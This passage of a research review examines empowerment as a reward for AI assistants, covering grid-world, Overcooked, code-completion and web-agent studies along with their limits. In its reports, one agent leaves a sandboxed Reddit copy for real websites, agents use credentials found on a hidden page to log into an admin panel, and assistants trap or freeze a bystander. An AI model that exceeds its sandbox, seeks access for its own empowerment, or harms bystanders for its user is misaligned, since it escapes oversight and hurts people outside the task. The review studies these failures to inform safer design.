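Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, removed the assistant's own variety but not the rest of the noise. They wanted an assistant that could learn just by watching another agent, the leader, without a simulator. They defined three measures of the leader's choice:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps.
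- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the state after n steps, given the assistant's actions.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Entropic choice contains both the leader's control and the uncertainty that neither agent's actions explain:

H(S'|A_assistant,s) = I(A_leader;S'|A_assistant,s) + H(S'|A_leader,A_assistant,s)

In the hallway, it gives the furniture mover 0 bits, because the assistant's actions fully explain the furniture. But an assistant that switches on a TV showing one of 16 pictures at random earns 4 bits. In a deterministic environment the last term is zero, and Franzmeyer and colleagues note that entropic choice then equals empowerment calculated for the leader's actual behaviour.

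Immediate choice isn't affected by the TV because it doesn't depend on the outcome. It is H(A|s), the first term of the inverse form of mutual information, without the subtracted term that accounts for different actions leading to the same outcome. The person who tries either handle equally often therefore has 1 bit of immediate choice even while the second door is locked, and unlocking it adds nothing. Franzmeyer and colleagues justify the measure by assuming that no two actions lead to the same state, but that assumption is false here.

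They first tested the assistant in a small grid with a door that stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. An assistant that looked far enough ahead held the door open so that the leader could reach an apple. In a second layout, the apple lay in a dead end. An assistant that had a short horizon and valued later rewards blocked the entrance, because a leader in a dead end has few choices. With a longer horizon, it kept out of the way. Du and colleagues' earlier method succeeded in both layouts only with a horizon of two steps.

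In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. An assistant rewarded for the leader's immediate choice eventually helped about as well as one that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three assistants rewarded for the leader's immediate choice protected it from pursuers better than assistants that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader, whereas immediate choice gave the assistants feedback at every step.

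In both games, immediate choice was computed directly from the leader's policy, so the assistants did not have to estimate it from observation. None of the games included a device like the TV, whose changes would have shown the difference between entropic choice and empowerment.

### Subtracting a prediction that leaves out the person

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimated the mutual information itself. Their assistant learns two scores for how well a future state s' fits the present. The first score takes the state, the assistant's action and the person's action as inputs. The second leaves out the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference, which for perfectly trained scores is

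r = log [ p(s'|s,a_person,a_assistant) / p(s'|s,a_assistant) ]

plus a constant. The future state s' comes from a random later time, so the reward can include delayed effects.

Both scores come from contrastive estimation with wrong candidates drawn from the whole batch. Used alone, this method also rewards anything the present state predicts, but that part appears in both scores and cancels when the second is subtracted from the first. In a room with a lamp and a frozen picture, where the person controls only the lamp, the first score averages 5 bits and the second 4, leaving the correct 1 bit.

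The assistant earns nothing for varying its present action, because both scores take that action into account. They don't account for its later actions. Random later actions lower the reward by making the outcome harder to trace back to the person, while actions that follow the person's lead raise it by increasing the person's influence.

Myers and colleagues saw an assistant follow a person's lead in this way in Overcooked, a cooking game that requires teamwork. It waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. The partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The average scores in three kitchens were:

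| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the partner's reward | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the grid world with two movable blocks, the new method learned more slowly than the variance proxy but reached a similar reward. With more blocks, it did much better than the proxy, which did worse than a random assistant.

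The method requires observing the person's actions, which may be hard outside a game. Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people, and they warn that an assistant able to restrict what it observes might exploit the reward.

### Assistants that complete predictable code

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a person types. Such assistants often write a long block that contains a wrong assumption, which the person then has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the person has a real decision to make. They prepared the training data as follows:

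1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each token, or piece of text, that follows the cut.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, and keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above 2^−η.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

With η = 0.32, the limit is about 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the combined probability after each token is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.25. Only the last value is below the limit, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the person.

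This procedure doesn't calculate empowerment. It relies on the inequality

I(A;S'|s) ≤ H(A|s)

where A is the next token the person writes and S' is later text. If a token is predictable, the person gives up little control by letting the assistant write it. But an unpredictable token need not matter. A programmer who is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "sum" makes a 1-bit choice that doesn't change what the program does. If S' is the finished text, the name remains visible there and the full bit counts, much like a gesture in the log. If S' is the program's behaviour, the bit should disappear, but the procedure has no step that would remove it.

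Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 programming problems, with another language model simulating the human programmer. Their training method raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 percent over a baseline that used ordinary fine-tuning. The simulating model had also written the programs in the training data, which could have favoured assistants trained to predict it, but the method also beat the baselines when a different model simulated the programmer.

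They then asked 18 people to solve programming problems with two assistants, without telling them which was which. One used the new method and the other was the same language model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion:

| Measure | New method | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
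| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. Only 61 percent found its suggestions more relevant, a difference that chance could explain. Multiplying the first and third rows gives an estimate of about 17 accepted suggestions per person with the new assistant and 21 with the other. The new assistant therefore seems to have pleased people partly by interrupting less. The study can't separate that benefit from that of stopping at the right places, because it didn't include an assistant that made equally few and short suggestions without the training.

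### Measuring a language model's own control

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses nearly the same estimator as Myers and colleagues, but conditions it on the language model's own actions. The goal is to measure how capable an agent is without writing tasks for it. The system first turns text into lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation count as similar.

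In two small games where the true values could be calculated, the estimates ranked states much as the true values did, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. However, the estimator's remaining error may vary between states, and some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. Error that varies between states would matter more if the estimates were used as a reward, because it could change which states an assistant prefers.

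Song and colleagues then tested agents on websites and customer-service tools. In three of four website categories, models with higher estimated empowerment generally earned more task reward. The fourth, online shopping, showed no such relationship, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices rather than in navigating. Across all the customer-service tests, the rank correlation with reward was 0.71 for empowerment and −0.71 for the entropy of visited states. Weaker models produced more varied behaviour, so a measure of variety alone tended to rank them above stronger ones.

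Even empowerment ranked the models backwards in one set of customer-service tasks, where all of them failed at least 93 percent of the time. The smaller models invented many different invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message. The mutual information was real because the messages depended on the commands, but the messages were useless to the customer. In another test, one model left the researchers' copy of Reddit and visited real websites in 40 percent of its attempts, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it was failing its tasks.

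The measure may also help people notice when an agent gains access to something. In one experiment, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when agents typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when they typed invalid ones. An agent rewarded for *its own* empowerment would have a reason to look for such passwords, which is why Ellis and colleagues distinguish their aim from training an assistant to empower itself.

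### Helping one person at another's expense

Most of these experiments involve one person and one assistant. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner added a bystander whom the assistant is not instructed to help in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025). They built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds in which a user and a bystander walk to goals while an assistant moves boxes. They found that increasing the user's empowerment could significantly reduce the bystander's influence and reward.

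A revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), measures the harm with a counterfactual baseline:

disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Both terms add up the bystander's influence over the next three steps, along the whole path. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to guess the user's goal. These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

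| What the assistant can do | Empowers the user | Guesses the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The results for the two aims differed significantly only in the bottom two rows. An assistant with more abilities could therefore do either less or more harm, depending on its aim.

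The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped behind a box in a corner because the user had no use for that corner. Leaving the box there counts as disempowerment because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved it. It would not count as harm if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

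Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-guessing assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. An exact empowerment reward can create the same incentive. Suppose a user chooses between two rooms, but one time in ten a bystander gets in the way and the user ends up in the other room. The user controls about 0.53 bits, as with the lamp with a loose contact, and freezing the bystander raises this to 1 bit. Noise that interferes with the user's actions lowers the reward, so the assistant gains by removing its source, including when the source is a person.

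In the experiment, the empowering assistant froze the bystander less. Yang and colleagues attribute this to their estimator, which simulates the user's future as if the bystander will keep moving at random. If the estimator had predicted the effect of freezing correctly, the assistant might have frozen the bystander more.

They also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment, in 110 layouts. An assistant that empowered only the user harmed the bystander in 106 of them. That is a much larger share than in the main experiment, so the two sets of layouts aren't directly comparable. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the reward the user earned.

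### Which objections better attribution answers

The argument for making people's empowerment an assistant's main aim is that control is useful for most goals, so the assistant doesn't have to know which one a person has. Franzmeyer and colleagues base this on a result by Turner and others that, under certain conditions, the best way to pursue most goals is to keep more options open. Myers and colleagues prove that a person's average reward is at least a constant times the square root of the assistant's long-horizon objective, provided that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and the person tends to choose better actions more often.

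Some objections to this argument apply only to poor estimates of control. If the measure is exact and conditioned on the person's actions, the assistant gets no reward for moving furniture at random, switching on a TV or steering towards turbulence.

Better attribution doesn't remove the reward for the log or the error messages, because the actions do determine them. To exclude them, a designer needs some knowledge of what people value.

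People also give up options to get what they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places. Suppose the family could choose among four holidays before having the child and has only one option afterwards. Its control over the destination falls from 2 bits to 0, so an assistant rewarded for that control has a reason to discourage the family from having the child. The calculation attributes every bit correctly, but the family wanted the child more than the holidays. The copilot that hovered and the assistant that blocked the dead end made the same kind of mistake. Song and colleagues point out that one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

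A longer horizon corrects this mistake only if the choice leads to more options later. It helped with the dead end because the leader could come back out. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, which would let an assistant help a person land once they clearly want to. But this again depends on guessing what the person wants.

Even with accurate measurements, someone still has to decide whose control should count. With equal weights, the joint reward would still let an assistant take 0.9 bits from a bystander to give its user 1 bit. Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise, and that with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what actions each of them can take. Myers and colleagues add that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an assistant that minimises a chosen person's empowerment, which someone could use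 against a political opponent. A more accurate estimator would also make that assistant more effective.
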